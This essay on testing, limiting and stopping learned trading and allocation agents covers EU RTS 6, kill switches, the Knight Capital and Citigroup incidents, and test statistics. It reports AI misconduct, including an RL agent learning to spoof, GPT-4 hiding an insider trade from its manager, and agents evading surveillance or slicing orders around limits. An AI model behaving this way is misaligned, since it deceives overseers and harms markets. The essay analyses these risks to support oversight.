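The learned rule mostly paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half. This rule depended on training the agent with simulated players that imitated real people. When the agent trained instead with simulated players that only maximised their own income, it learned to pay mainly the three poorer ones. The richer player soon stopped contributing, everyone was worse off, and 57% of the people who tried both rules preferred the original.

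These votes are good evidence that people liked the rule after using it, but they don't show that it was fair. Three poorer players can always outvote a richer one, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a majority over a minority. In the most unequal version, where the poorer players had only 2 coins each, the learned rule got 47% of the vote against a rule that paid players by the fraction they contributed, which was not a reliable difference. The players were online volunteers in Britain and the United States, with at most £8 at stake. The researchers also decided who could vote and what counted as winning, so the objective still included choices that nobody had voted on.

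### A learned rule that people could rewrite

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which researchers gave the agent a different objective and then asked players what they thought of the result. Four players shared a pool of 200 units. In each round, the allocation rule gave out units, and each player decided how many to return. Returned units grew by 40%, but the pool could never exceed 200, and the game ended if the pool ran out. The researchers trained the agent to maximise the total that all players kept over the game.

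Equal shares usually led to collapse, because players could rely on what others returned. Sharing in proportion to past returns kept more games going, but anyone who returned nothing once got nothing from then on. The learned rule produced about 150% more for the players than this proportional rule, and divided it more equally. It withheld units from players who returned too little, usually for one to five rounds, and then offered them a generous amount. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

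The researchers then wrote a simple rule based on that last habit. It mixes equal and proportional sharing, giving equal sharing a weight of (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool. When the pool is full, everyone gets the same. At 190 units the weight falls to about 32%, and at 180 to about 10%. In tests with new players, this rule did about as well as the learned agent and gave more equal results. A retrained agent later earned more in total but again shared the earnings less equally.

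Players clearly preferred the written rule. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and more of them wanted to play under it again. However, they had read an explanation of how the rule worked, but only a statement of the agent's goal. Some of their preference may therefore have been for the fuller explanation rather than the rule itself. A fairer comparison would also have described, at least roughly, how the agent tended to behave.

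The result is still useful for designers, because the rule that people preferred contained no learned part when it ran. The researchers used the agent to find out what kind of rule worked, and could then write one that anyone can check with a calculator. This may be harder outside a game with four players and one pool. But a public body that wants to use a learned allocation agent should at least try to write down what the agent has learned as a rule, and measure how much performance it would lose by using that rule instead.

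### Physical limits and disputed aims

Engineers can bound a cooling agent more tightly than most trading agents because they know a great deal about how the equipment responds. A chiller does not adapt to the controller's strategy, as other traders can. Byrd's trading agent could profit by misleading traders who watched the order book, an option a cooling agent does not have. If the water gets too warm, a working sensor shows it within minutes and the written rules can take over.

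The other systems fall in between. Amazon's assumption that its orders don't affect suppliers was reasonable for a trial of 10,000 products. The assumption is less safe for an agent that orders everything on a large platform, because suppliers may notice the pattern and change their prices or delivery times. Lyft's drivers can work elsewhere in the city or for a competitor. Travellers can cancel a trip when a country tightens its rules, and the players in Koster and colleagues' games changed how much they gave under different rules. Designers of these systems, like designers of trading agents, need to ask how people would respond if they understood the policy.

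Tighter limits do not settle a dispute about fairness. Greece could have capped the share of tests for any one nationality, but that would also have been a decision about whom to test. Someone with the authority to make that decision has to approve the cap, the objective and the amount of exploration. In Greece, the designers met twice a week with a government committee of scientists and policymakers. Lyft chose the objective for both drivers and riders.

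People find it hard to approve a formula when they can't say how much the things it trades off are worth. When Greek officials planned which laboratories would serve which ports, they would not say how many euros an extra detected infection was worth. Bastani and colleagues showed them several plans, with the number of delivery routes and the expected infections found under each, and let them choose. Designers could do the same for an allocation objective by showing officials how many infections each version would find, what share of each nationality it would test and how many tests it would use for learning.

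## Testing before release and after every change

When training ends, the developers know what they rewarded but not what the agent has learned to do. For a trading agent, they find out by testing it in stages, from single functions on a developer's computer to small trades on a real exchange. The European Commission's 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, makes many of these tests compulsory in the EU. Britain applies its own version.

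The testing rules cover any algorithm that leads to the execution of orders, but not a program that only decides what to buy or sell if a person then carries out the trades by hand. According to ESMA's February 2026 briefing to national supervisors, trading is still algorithmic if a computer chose the price, timing or size of an order and a trader then authorised it. A language-model agent at an EU investment firm would therefore need testing even if a person approved every trade.

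### From single functions to real trades

Suppose a broker wants to use Espana and colleagues' execution agent, which has 600 seconds to buy 25 shares, on a real exchange. The developers would start with unit tests, which check one piece of the program at a time. One test might confirm that the reward formula gives the right number for a known purchase. Another might give the network a fixed state and check its choice. For example, if the agent still needs ten shares at its last decision and ten are on offer at the starting price, it should buy all ten. Such tests reveal errors only in the situations developers thought to test. Byrd's honest trader had sixteen possible situations, so a developer could test them all, but an agent that receives prices and volumes has far too many.

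RTS 6 requires conformance tests before release, before a material update and after a material change to the exchange's systems. The tests must show that the program interacts with the exchange's matching rules as intended and processes the exchange's data correctly. They reveal little about the policy, since an agent can send correctly formatted orders at very bad times. But they can expose differences between the exchange and the simulator. For example, the simulator may have let the agent buy half of the five shares on offer during training, while the exchange rejects an order for 2.5 shares.

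Next, the developers can replay recorded order books from days that the agent did not train on. Replay understates the cost of large orders, but it is useful for comparing two versions of an agent, because both face the same market. If the old version buys in 40 of 1,000 recorded situations and the new one buys in 90, the developers can look up the situations where the choice changed and try to work out why.

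In a simulator where other traders react to the agent, it can gain by influencing them, as Byrd's spoofing agent did. This is therefore the first stage that can show whether the agent profits from manipulation. Testers should use a different simulator from the one used in training. Otherwise, any mistaken assumption about how traders react will shape both the policy and the test, and the test will not reveal it.

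The last stage is a limited live release. RTS 6 requires the firm to first set limits on the number of assets the agent trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of exchanges it uses. The limits are also meant for algorithms that have already worked well on another exchange. Only this stage can show how real traders respond to the agent. But small trades are a poor guide to large ones, because a sequence of orders that misleads nobody at 100 shares may move the price at 2,500. Each time the firm raises a limit, it should therefore watch the agent as closely as it did at the first release.

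### Stress tests

RTS 6 requires firms to test each year whether their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages they sent and received, and twice their highest trading volume, during the previous six months. The regulation refers to the peak number of messages, although one sentence in ESMA's briefing could be read as referring to the six-month total.

If a firm's busiest day had 40 million messages, it would test its systems with 80 million. The regulation doesn't specify whether the peak is for a day, a minute or a second. Over a trading day of eight and a half hours, 80 million messages come to about 2,600 a second, but in a crash a firm might receive many times that number in its busiest second. The six-month window is also short, so after a quiet half-year with a peak of 10 million, the firm would only have to test with 20 million, even if a crash the year before had produced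 40 million.

Extra traffic tests the computers more than the policy, because twice as many ordinary messages still describe an ordinary market. But it can reveal that an agent has not learned to allow for delay. An agent trained in a simulator with no delay has learned to treat the order book it receives as current. If the data arrive half a second late, it may try to buy ten shares that somebody else has already bought. Testers can check for this by delaying the data.

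RTS 6 separately requires an algorithm to keep working effectively in stressed market conditions. This requirement covers the agent's decisions as well as its computers, so testers have to invent difficult situations. For the execution agent, they might remove all the sellers for most of the 600 seconds and bring them back at a much higher price for the last decision. If the reward subtracts 5 for every missing share, buying a share at 4 above the starting price costs the agent less than missing it, while buying at 6 above costs more. An agent that buys at 6 above has not learned the objective properly in that situation. If it buys at 4 above and the client is unhappy, the agent has followed its reward and the designer should reconsider the penalty.

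### What firms test in practice

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money apply RTS 6. Most did the required conformance tests, and all released new algorithms cautiously, starting with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. Simulation tests varied much more. Some firms replayed periods of market stress, some invented scenarios and some did both. The better firms added new episodes of stress to their test data soon after they happened. Other firms' tests lacked sophistication or did not appear to cover a wide range of market scenarios.

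Some firms used simulation tests mainly to check that the algorithm worked properly, and considered misconduct more thoroughly in their surveillance of completed trades. This approach makes some sense for a hand-written algorithm, which will not usually spoof unless somebody programs it to. A learning agent can learn to spoof without anyone intending it, and surveillance of completed trades would catch the spoofing only after it had misled people on a real exchange. A firm could run its existing surveillance software on the agent's simulated orders before release. It should keep that software out of training so that the agent cannot learn to evade it.

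The FCA doesn't report how many firms fell short on each point or distinguish learned algorithms from hand-written ones. In a later reply to an information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*, the FCA disclosed that it had required two of the ten firms to provide attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm will meet the requirements.

In October 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services*, a collection of good and poor practice. It covers many kinds of firm and mostly concerns matters such as customer service, so it is weak evidence about trading. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, and some accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them. In the 2025 review, trading firms that bought their algorithms had likewise relied on the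 supplier's simulation tests. Under RTS 6, a firm remains fully responsible for testing, whoever wrote the software.

According to law firms' summaries, the FCA's suggestions include stress tests before release (Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way*, 2026) and low-risk pilots (Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services*, 2026). The FCA also warned firms against depending on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes. If a trader keeps rejecting the same kind of order, the firm should consider changing the model or how the firm uses it. The FCA's publication creates no new requirements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking*, 2026).

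### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose an agent completes 300 test days without misbehaving. If its probability of misbehaving is p each day, independently of other days, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. With p at 1%, this is about 5%. A clean record therefore rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of clean days gives approximately this upper limit.

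A rate of 1% would be far too high in practice, because the agent would misbehave on two or three of the roughly 252 trading days in a year. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, a firm needs about 30,000 days without misbehaviour, or 119 years of trading. Even that rate might be too high, since a firm that runs 100 such agents would again expect two or three bad days a year.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. When a test reveals a fault, the developers normally retrain the agent and test it again. Suppose they test 14 versions this way and the retraining never helps, so that every version misbehaves on 1% of days. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-day test by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. A reviewer who sees only the final result would find a clean record. The firm should therefore report how many versions it tested, and test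 the one it chooses on days that it has not used for any of the others.

A simulator can run 30,000 days quickly, but the bound then applies only to the simulated market. A firm could instead replay 250 recorded days 120 times each, but those 30,000 runs would cover only 250 different days. If the agent's misbehaviour depends mainly on what the market does, the bound would be closer to 3/250, or 1.2%.

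The calculation also assumes that future days resemble the test days, and markets change. Suppose the agent behaves perfectly in calm markets but misbehaves on one in ten days of market stress. If only three of its 300 test days were stressed, it had a 73% chance of completing the test without misbehaving. In a turbulent year with 50 stressed days, it would misbehave on about five, or 2% of the year's trading days, which is twice the rate that the test seemed to rule out, even though the agent has not changed. Other traders can make misbehaviour more frequent by learning what triggers it and provoking it.

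Testers can do better by creating difficult conditions instead of waiting for them. If the agent gets through 3,000 simulated days of stress without a fault, its fault rate on such days is probably below 0.1%. If no more than one real day in ten is stressed, stressed days would add at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall fault rate. This result depends on the simulator reproducing the kind of stress that matters, and on an estimate of how common stress will be.

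Designers can rule out some behaviour without a statistical test. Byrd's restricted agent will never leave an order in the book because that move is not on its list, so confirming this doesn't require 119 years of observation. Firms with little test data can get more assurance by removing moves than by adding a few hundred days of testing.

### Retraining as a change

A clean record applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. RTS 6 requires further testing after substantial changes to a trading system, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise a substantial update before release. The regulation doesn't define a substantial update. ESMA's briefing discusses the term together with "material change", which it defines as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risk profile or its compliance with the rules. It lists six types of change after which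 it would be good practice to consider retesting. The examples below apply them to the execution agent.

| Type of change | Example for the execution agent |
|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | Adding a fourth move, such as buying a quarter of the shares on offer |
| Execution behaviour | Letting it leave limit orders in the book |
| Scope | Using it for a thinly traded share |
| Risk controls | Widening the range of prices at which it can buy |
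| External dependencies | Getting order-book data from a new supplier |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining the network on more recent data |

The last row is awkward for firms that retrain often. Retraining can always alter behaviour, so under ESMA's definition every retraining seems to be a material change. A market maker that recalculates its weights every night would need about 250 rounds of tests and approvals a year. But in the briefing ESMA also describes recalibrations as minor or small changes, and asks firms to manage the risk that they add up to a material one "without it being tested". This suggests that ESMA expects firms to set a threshold, although it doesn't propose one. ESMA describes the briefing as non-binding, so a firm could define a material change differently, but it would still have to meet RTS 6.

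The version a firm compares against matters as much as the threshold for retesting. Suppose a firm runs each night's version on the same 10,000 recorded situations and orders a full retest if more than 2% of the decisions differ from the previous night's. If 0.5% of decisions change every night, the firm never retests, and after 60 nights as many as 30% of the decisions could differ from those of the last fully tested version. If the firm compares each new version with the last fully tested one instead, the same nightly changes could trigger a retest on the fifth night.

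A count of changed decisions can miss the important ones. The 10,000 situations might include only 20 from a market crash, and the agent could behave differently in all 20 while changing only 0.2% of its decisions overall. The firm should therefore keep a separate set of stressed situations with a stricter threshold.

An agent that learns while it trades is even harder to test, because the first update replaces the version that was tested. The firm can instead test the learning process by letting many copies trade and learn through months of simulated markets, then looking at the range of policies they end up with. It would then approve the whole process, and could stop the updates if the live agent moved outside that range.

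Users of a language model may not know when it has changed, because its developer makes the changes. The FCA's 2026 publication recommends that firms get notice of updates from their suppliers. In one of its examples, a firm had to redesign a product after the supplier retired the underlying model. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their AI systems changed. A broker that offers outside models could run a fixed set of test mandates every day and compare the resulting orders, which might reveal an unannounced update.

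### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

Manual changes can alter a model's behaviour as much as retraining can. In January 2025, the SEC announced a settlement with Two Sigma, an investment manager that trades largely by computer model. According to the SEC, employees had recognised by March 2019 that some models had vulnerabilities that could hurt clients' returns, but the firm did not deal with them until August 2023. The SEC also found that the firm had failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. These changes led the firm to make investment decisions for its clients that it would not otherwise have made.

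Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. It also agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The penalties also covered a breach of whistleblower rules.

The SEC's case concerned a person who could alter models already in use, and it did not depend on a learning method having gone wrong. No test before release can protect against such changes, and a firm that checked its models only after scheduled retraining would have missed them. A daily comparison of the live models with the approved versions could have revealed the changes, whoever or whatever had made them.

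A simple way to detect changes to an approved model is to calculate its digital fingerprint, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. The firm can set the trading program to block any model whose fingerprint is not on the approved list. The fingerprint shows only that the file has changed, so the firm still has to compare the two versions' decisions to find out how much the change matters.

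RTS 6 also requires firms to record when each material change to their software was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. These categories suit an employee's edit better than an automatic nightly retraining. For the retraining, the most useful names to record are probably those of the person who set it up and the person who approved its limits.

In the FCA's 2025 review, some firms had a senior manager approve every change, however small. Some also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial. Neither practice would stop an employee from bypassing the approval process, so firms also have to control who can edit a live model.

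### Judging orders or explaining them

The firms in the AFM's 2022 study argued that supervisors should judge a trading algorithm by the orders it sends. The AFM replied that when behaviour looks suspicious, the firm must be able to explain it.

There are good reasons for the firms' view. An algorithm's orders affect other traders regardless of how it produced those orders. A model with a thousand overlapping inputs may have no short, accurate explanation. Explanations can also be false. In Apollo Research's experiment, GPT-4 traded on an inside tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. The FCA has a related concern about firms that explain how a model works without showing that it produces good outcomes, though Lewis Silkin reports this concern in relation to consumers.

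Judging an agent only by its orders is a weak test because a firm sees so few of the orders the agent might send. As the arithmetic of clean test days shows, an agent with a good record may still commit rare but serious misconduct. Testers can better decide where to look if they have some understanding of why the agent acts. For example, if they know that it buys whenever waiting buyers outnumber sellers, they can test what happens when another trader fakes that imbalance.

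Orders can also be ambiguous. Suppose an agent bids for 2,500 shares, sells 100 a few seconds later and then cancels the bid. An honest market maker might do this because the market had moved, while a spoofer would do it to raise the price before selling. The orders could be identical in both cases, so a supervisor would need more information to tell them apart.

An experiment might answer the question, though a list of the network's weights would not. If the firm has saved the version of the agent it ran, the agent's state and any random numbers it used, it can rerun the decision with one input changed. It could check, for example, whether the agent would still have cancelled the bid if the market had not moved. It could also put the agent in a simulator where other traders ignore large bids. An honest bid would still be worth placing there, because it sometimes buys shares at a good price.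 If the agent's large bids only lost money in the simulator, they had probably been profitable because they misled other traders.

The AFM's view is therefore better for suspicious behaviour, as long as an explanation means a testable claim about the agent. Demanding such an explanation for every order would be unreasonable when an agent sends millions. For ordinary trading, the firms are right that results are more informative than a description of the model.

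The EU's RTS 6 already requires firms to test how their algorithms behave. Compliance staff must also have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and stay in contact with colleagues who know the details. ESMA goes further in its briefing, asking that algorithms be explainable and that the firm be able to "adequately explain how AI impacts their algorithms' decision-making". The firm is responsible for this, so a compliance officer doesn't have to be able to explain a neural network without help.

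ESMA doesn't define an adequate explanation. A general account of the model's inputs and purpose might satisfy a supervisor on a routine visit, but it wouldn't show why the agent cancelled a particular bid. The FCA found that compliance staff at some of the ten firms it reviewed lacked the technical knowledge to challenge how algorithms traded. Such staff might not recognise a poor explanation. They could still ask the developers to rerun the decision in front of them, but the developers can do so only if the firm was already keeping the necessary records before the suspicious trade.

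## Limiting and stopping an agent in live use

Even thorough tests miss some situations that an agent will meet in a live market, so firms also use pre-trade controls, which automatically check each order against written limits and can block it before it reaches the exchange. These controls can block an oversized order whether an agent learned to send it, a programmer made a mistake or a trader typed an extra zero. A firm can therefore limit an agent without understanding its policy.

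### The controls and who operates them

| Control | What it does | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Price band, or collar | Blocks orders too far from a reference price | The trading firm or its broker |
| Caps on order size and value | Block any single order above a set number of shares or amount of money | The trading firm or its broker |
| Position and loss limits | Block orders once total holdings or losses reach a set level | The trading firm or its broker |
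| Message limit | Caps the number of orders, changes and cancellations in a given time | The trading firm or its broker |
| Kill switch | Cancels open orders and stops new ones at once | The trading firm or its broker |
| Circuit breaker | Pauses trading in one share or a whole market after a large price move | The exchange |

In the EU, a firm that runs an algorithm must set its own controls and cannot rely only on the exchange's. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) lists the required controls: price collars, limits on order value, order volume and messages, and a throttle on how often a strategy can repeat itself. Firms must apply them as hard blocks, which traders cannot override. Trading, risk and compliance staff set the thresholds together. ESMA also recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold but do not stop the order.

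The US Market Access Rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), makes the broker responsible for checking orders, because they reach the exchange through the broker's connection. Brokers must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial limits, so a customer who connects a language-model agent to a US broker cannot loosen them by rewriting the agent's mandate. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. In the EU, a firm that lets clients trade through its connection must also run its own checks, separate from theirs.

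The European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their open orders immediately, on every exchange they use. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, since otherwise it would have to stop everything to stop one faulty agent. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that firms can use several switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all orders. The US rule does not mention a kill switch.

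The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have their own arrangements for managing volatility. Nasdaq Stockholm, for example, halts trading in a share if its price moves too far from the last price or the day's opening price, with a separate threshold for each share, according to BloombergQuint's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*.

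### Why a cap on each order is not enough

Suppose a firm caps orders at 10,000 shares and the share price is €50. Each order can be worth up to €500,000. If a faulty agent sends 100 orders a second, it can buy €50 million of shares a second, or €3 billion a minute, without exceeding the cap. A message limit of ten orders a second would slow this to €5 million a second, but the total would keep growing.

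Only a cumulative limit caps the total. If the firm limits the agent's position to €5 million, the check blocks the eleventh order, a tenth of a second after the fault begins. If the price then falls by 4%, the firm loses €200,000.

A position limit must count open orders as well as completed trades. If it counts only completed trades and confirmations take half a second to arrive, the agent can send another 50 orders, worth €25 million, before the count updates. The firm also needs a loss limit, because a position limit doesn't catch losses from repeated buying and selling. An agent that keeps buying 10,000 shares at €50.00 and selling them at €49.90 never holds many shares, but it loses €1,000 each time. At 50 such round trips a second, it would lose €3 million a minute.

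Price bands can fail in a similar way. Suppose the band allows orders within 4% of the last trade. A selling agent could push the price down by 4%, then by another 4%, and after ten steps the price would be 34% lower. The FIX Trading Community, which maintains a messaging standard for trading, notes in its technical documentation that RTS 6 therefore requires price bands, or collars, to work both on each order and over a period of time. A band measured from the day's opening price would block the second step.

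### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million because of about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The cause was its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the fault developed:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using one of the router's functions but left the code on its servers.
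2. This code relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old code.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on the old function. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
4. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran the old code and kept sending orders, because it no longer had a counter to stop it.

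The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and a short position of about $3.15 billion.

The trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a cap on order size would not have helped. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but it had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately.

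Knight's staff could not make up for the missing control. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. The main monitoring screen showed positions without their limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, and those servers began to run the old code too.

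The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first the SEC had brought under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

### The European flash crash of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units. At roughly $7,650 a unit, this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. Several controls then reduced the damage.

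| Stage | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| What the trader intended | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| After two hard blocks in the order-entry system | $196 billion |
| After further blocks in the electronic trading system | $189 billion |
| After that system suspended 242 orders | about $26 billion |
| What the system sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

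The order-entry system displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 lines visible. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without noticing the mistake. An execution algorithm then began to sell the shares on a schedule spread over the rest of the day, which helps explain why it had sold so little when the trader cancelled the orders 14 minutes later.

Even so, share indices in Denmark, Finland and Sweden fell by about 6.5%, 7% and 8% respectively, and took about seven minutes to recover, according to Nasdaq Stockholm (2024). Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, fined Citigroup about £62 million in total.

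As at Knight, the most important missing control was a limit on the total. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of a whole basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. London limited each stock to $2 billion, but the orders in the basket averaged only $1.27 billion. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that Citigroup later cut the per-stock limit to $250 million. A basket of 349 stocks could still total $87 billion under that limit.

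Limits can also become outdated. Citigroup had raised one of its thresholds for suspending live orders when markets became volatile at the start of the pandemic, and had not checked since whether the new level was effective. ESMA now expects firms to count how often each control is triggered. A control that has never blocked anything may be too loose.

The people who should have noticed the error did not, and the trader eventually found it. The team that normally monitored these trades was on leave, and the team covering for it did not react to 284 alerts. Another team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders.

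Exchanges' trading halts did not prevent the fall either. The following month, ESMA's chair, Verena Ross, said the crash showed a need to review the halts, as Jones (2022) reported in *LME launches reporting of OTC positions after nickel chaos*.

### Where the danger lies

Neither incident involved a learning agent. Knight's router was running old code and Citigroup's algorithm was carrying out a trader's instructions. The losses grew because a program could trade quickly, no working control limited the total, and people reacted too slowly. Those weaknesses would be just as dangerous with a learned agent, so a firm that plans to use one should first fix its ordinary controls.

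These two incidents only weakly support the claim that learning adds little danger of its own, though. Both errors were too large to miss, but an agent that misled other traders a little every day might never cause a visible crash. Regulators' lists of past incidents probably leave out most misconduct of this kind, whether by people or programs.

Learning also makes it easier to get round a limit. ESMA says traders must not evade a hard block by slicing the blocked order into smaller ones. A learning agent that has practised under a 10,000-share cap could discover slicing by itself, because the smaller orders go through and earn a reward. ESMA expects firms to check both the original order and the running total of its slices. It also asks them, when setting limits, to consider the full range of signals an AI model might produce, because a range based on past behaviour may not hold after retraining.

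### Misconduct within the limits

Manipulation does not require large orders. Byrd's unrestricted agent was profitable even with orders of 750 shares. Its bait orders were far smaller than a 10,000-share cap and priced only slightly below the current price, so neither the cap nor a price band would have blocked them. A loss limit would not have stopped the agent either, because it usually made money.

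Collusion is even harder to catch with caps on size, positions and messages. Dou and colleagues' speculators raised their profits by trading less than they would have under competition, and caps cannot detect this because they restrict excessive activity.

Firms therefore also need surveillance, which looks for suspicious patterns across many orders. RTS 6 requires surveillance systems to produce alerts by the following day. Firms must also monitor trading in real time, and both the trader in charge of the algorithm and risk staff independent of that trader do this. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent enough. In the United States, *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists reviews for potentially manipulative trading among brokers' practices.

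False alarms limit what surveillance can do. Byrd's spoofing detector raised 36 false alarms among about 505,000 honest blocks of twenty messages. A firm that sends 40 million messages a day sends 2 million such blocks, so the same error rate would produce about 143 false alarms a day. If two blocks a day were real spoofing, staff would have to investigate about 145 alerts to find them. Byrd's detector worked in a simulated market, and real systems may well do worse.

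Surveillance at a single firm is unlikely to reveal tacit collusion, because the firm sees only its own orders. A supervisor can combine several firms' records, but it still has to estimate what the firms would have earned under competition. In its April 2026 report, the AFM asks whether supervisors need more powers to act when interactions between models disrupt a market, but it does not say what those powers should be.

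### What a log should contain

For self-learning algorithms, the AFM proposes records of model versions, retraining, changes to the objective and interventions. These records would help an investigator narrow down the cause of a change in behaviour. Suppose an agent cancels 60% of its orders on Monday and 85% on Tuesday. If the log shows that the firm retrained it on Monday night, the investigator can run both versions on Tuesday's data. If both cancel about 85%, the market probably caused the change, whereas if only the new version does, the retraining did.

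Interventions are also evidence. If traders paused the agent four times in a month, somebody probably saw something wrong, even if no alert went off. A change to the objective may explain a new pattern in the agent's behaviour, for instance if the firm halved the penalty for holding shares the day before the agent started building large positions.

The four kinds of record in the proposal show what people did to the model, but not what information it had when it placed a particular order. An investigator would need that information to rerun the decision. The AFM warns that the audit trail can become less complete as a model draws on more data feeds and suppliers. It adds that an algorithm may randomise its timing or spread its orders over several exchanges, which makes patterns harder to see. The AFM presents its report as a basis for debate, so its list is not yet binding.

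### A stop for the whole market

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of stopping AI trading across a whole market. In her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), published on 30 June, she warned that agents could worsen a crisis if they all responded to the same trigger in a similar way. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which design choices cause such herding.

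Breeden said this work "can also explore" whether markets need guardrails for a meltdown caused by malfunctioning AI models. Like a circuit breaker or a kill switch, these would restrict or halt trading, but across the whole market. Seers's Reuters report, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, describes these guardrails as under consideration and says the speech signalled a need for AI-specific rules. Breeden was more tentative in the speech, raising the guardrails as a research question and saying only that more sophisticated governance "may be needed". Breeden also noted that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

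Breeden also says in the speech that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic". Breeden does not explain this at length, but arithmetic supports it. If an agent sends 100 orders a second and a person needs five seconds to check each one, the firm needs 500 people checking continuously. They might also check carelessly, as the Citigroup trader's response to 711 warnings suggests. Human approval is more practical for rare, important decisions, such as raising a limit or restarting an agent after a stop.

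A stop that applied only to AI would be hard to define. ESMA says that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, so halting all algorithmic orders would nearly shut the market. Halting only learned agents would require a rule for deciding which agents count as learned. It is unclear, for example, whether the halt should cover a market maker that uses a learned price prediction and a hand-written trading rule. Ordinary circuit breakers avoid this problem because they apply to all traders.

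### When stopping does harm

The main objection to kill switches is that a sudden stop can disrupt a market. Suppose buyers are bidding for 1,000 shares at €50.00, and one market-making agent is bidding for 800 of them. The next-best bids are for 1,000 shares at €49.50. If the firm stops the agent and its bids disappear, somebody who sells 1,000 shares gets €49,600 instead of €50,000. If the fall in price triggers stops at other firms, more bids disappear and the price falls further.

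A kill switch leaves the firm with the positions the agent has already taken. Knight still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions after its router stopped. An agent that buys shares and sells futures to offset the risk could leave its firm exposed if it is stopped between the two trades.

In 2017, ESMA suggested that a firm with a single kill button should combine it with "adequate and gradual procedures" to avoid disorderly markets. Gradual withdrawal suits a market maker that is working properly but has reached a limit. The firm could first block orders that increase the agent's position, then withdraw its other orders over a minute or so. For a fault like Knight's, gradual withdrawal would be a mistake, because every extra minute would have added about $150 million to the unwanted positions. Firms should decide before an emergency which faults need which kind of stop.

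If a firm stops an execution agent halfway through a client's order, it can buy or sell the rest using a simpler alternative, a written schedule of equal blocks. This is much like a cooling plant switching to written rules when its learned controller fails.

In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog, Denton suggests that cutting off an agent's access to payment systems could serve as a kill switch. This wouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation, and the authorities could reverse it. Denton acknowledges that agents could use cryptocurrency instead, but argues that they would usually still need the regulated system to turn it into ordinary money.

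Cutting off all payments could block ones that the user needs, such as rent or the cash a broker demands to keep a position open. Denton also lists milder measures, including caps on how much an agent can spend, restrictions on what it can pay for, and checks on unusual transactions. With a cap of £200 a day, for example, an agent could keep buying groceries but could not empty the account. Full cut-offs would then be reserved for high-risk situations. Restoring access later does not undo a missed payment, so anyone who relies on an agent for essential payments should have another way to make them.

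## Who answers for behaviour nobody wrote

Stopping an agent limits the damage but leaves open who is responsible for it. When a hand-written program breaks the law, a court can read the program and ask its author why it works that way. Courts in the United States and Singapore have relied on this approach, but it is much harder to use when the behaviour came from training.

### Intent in a program's design

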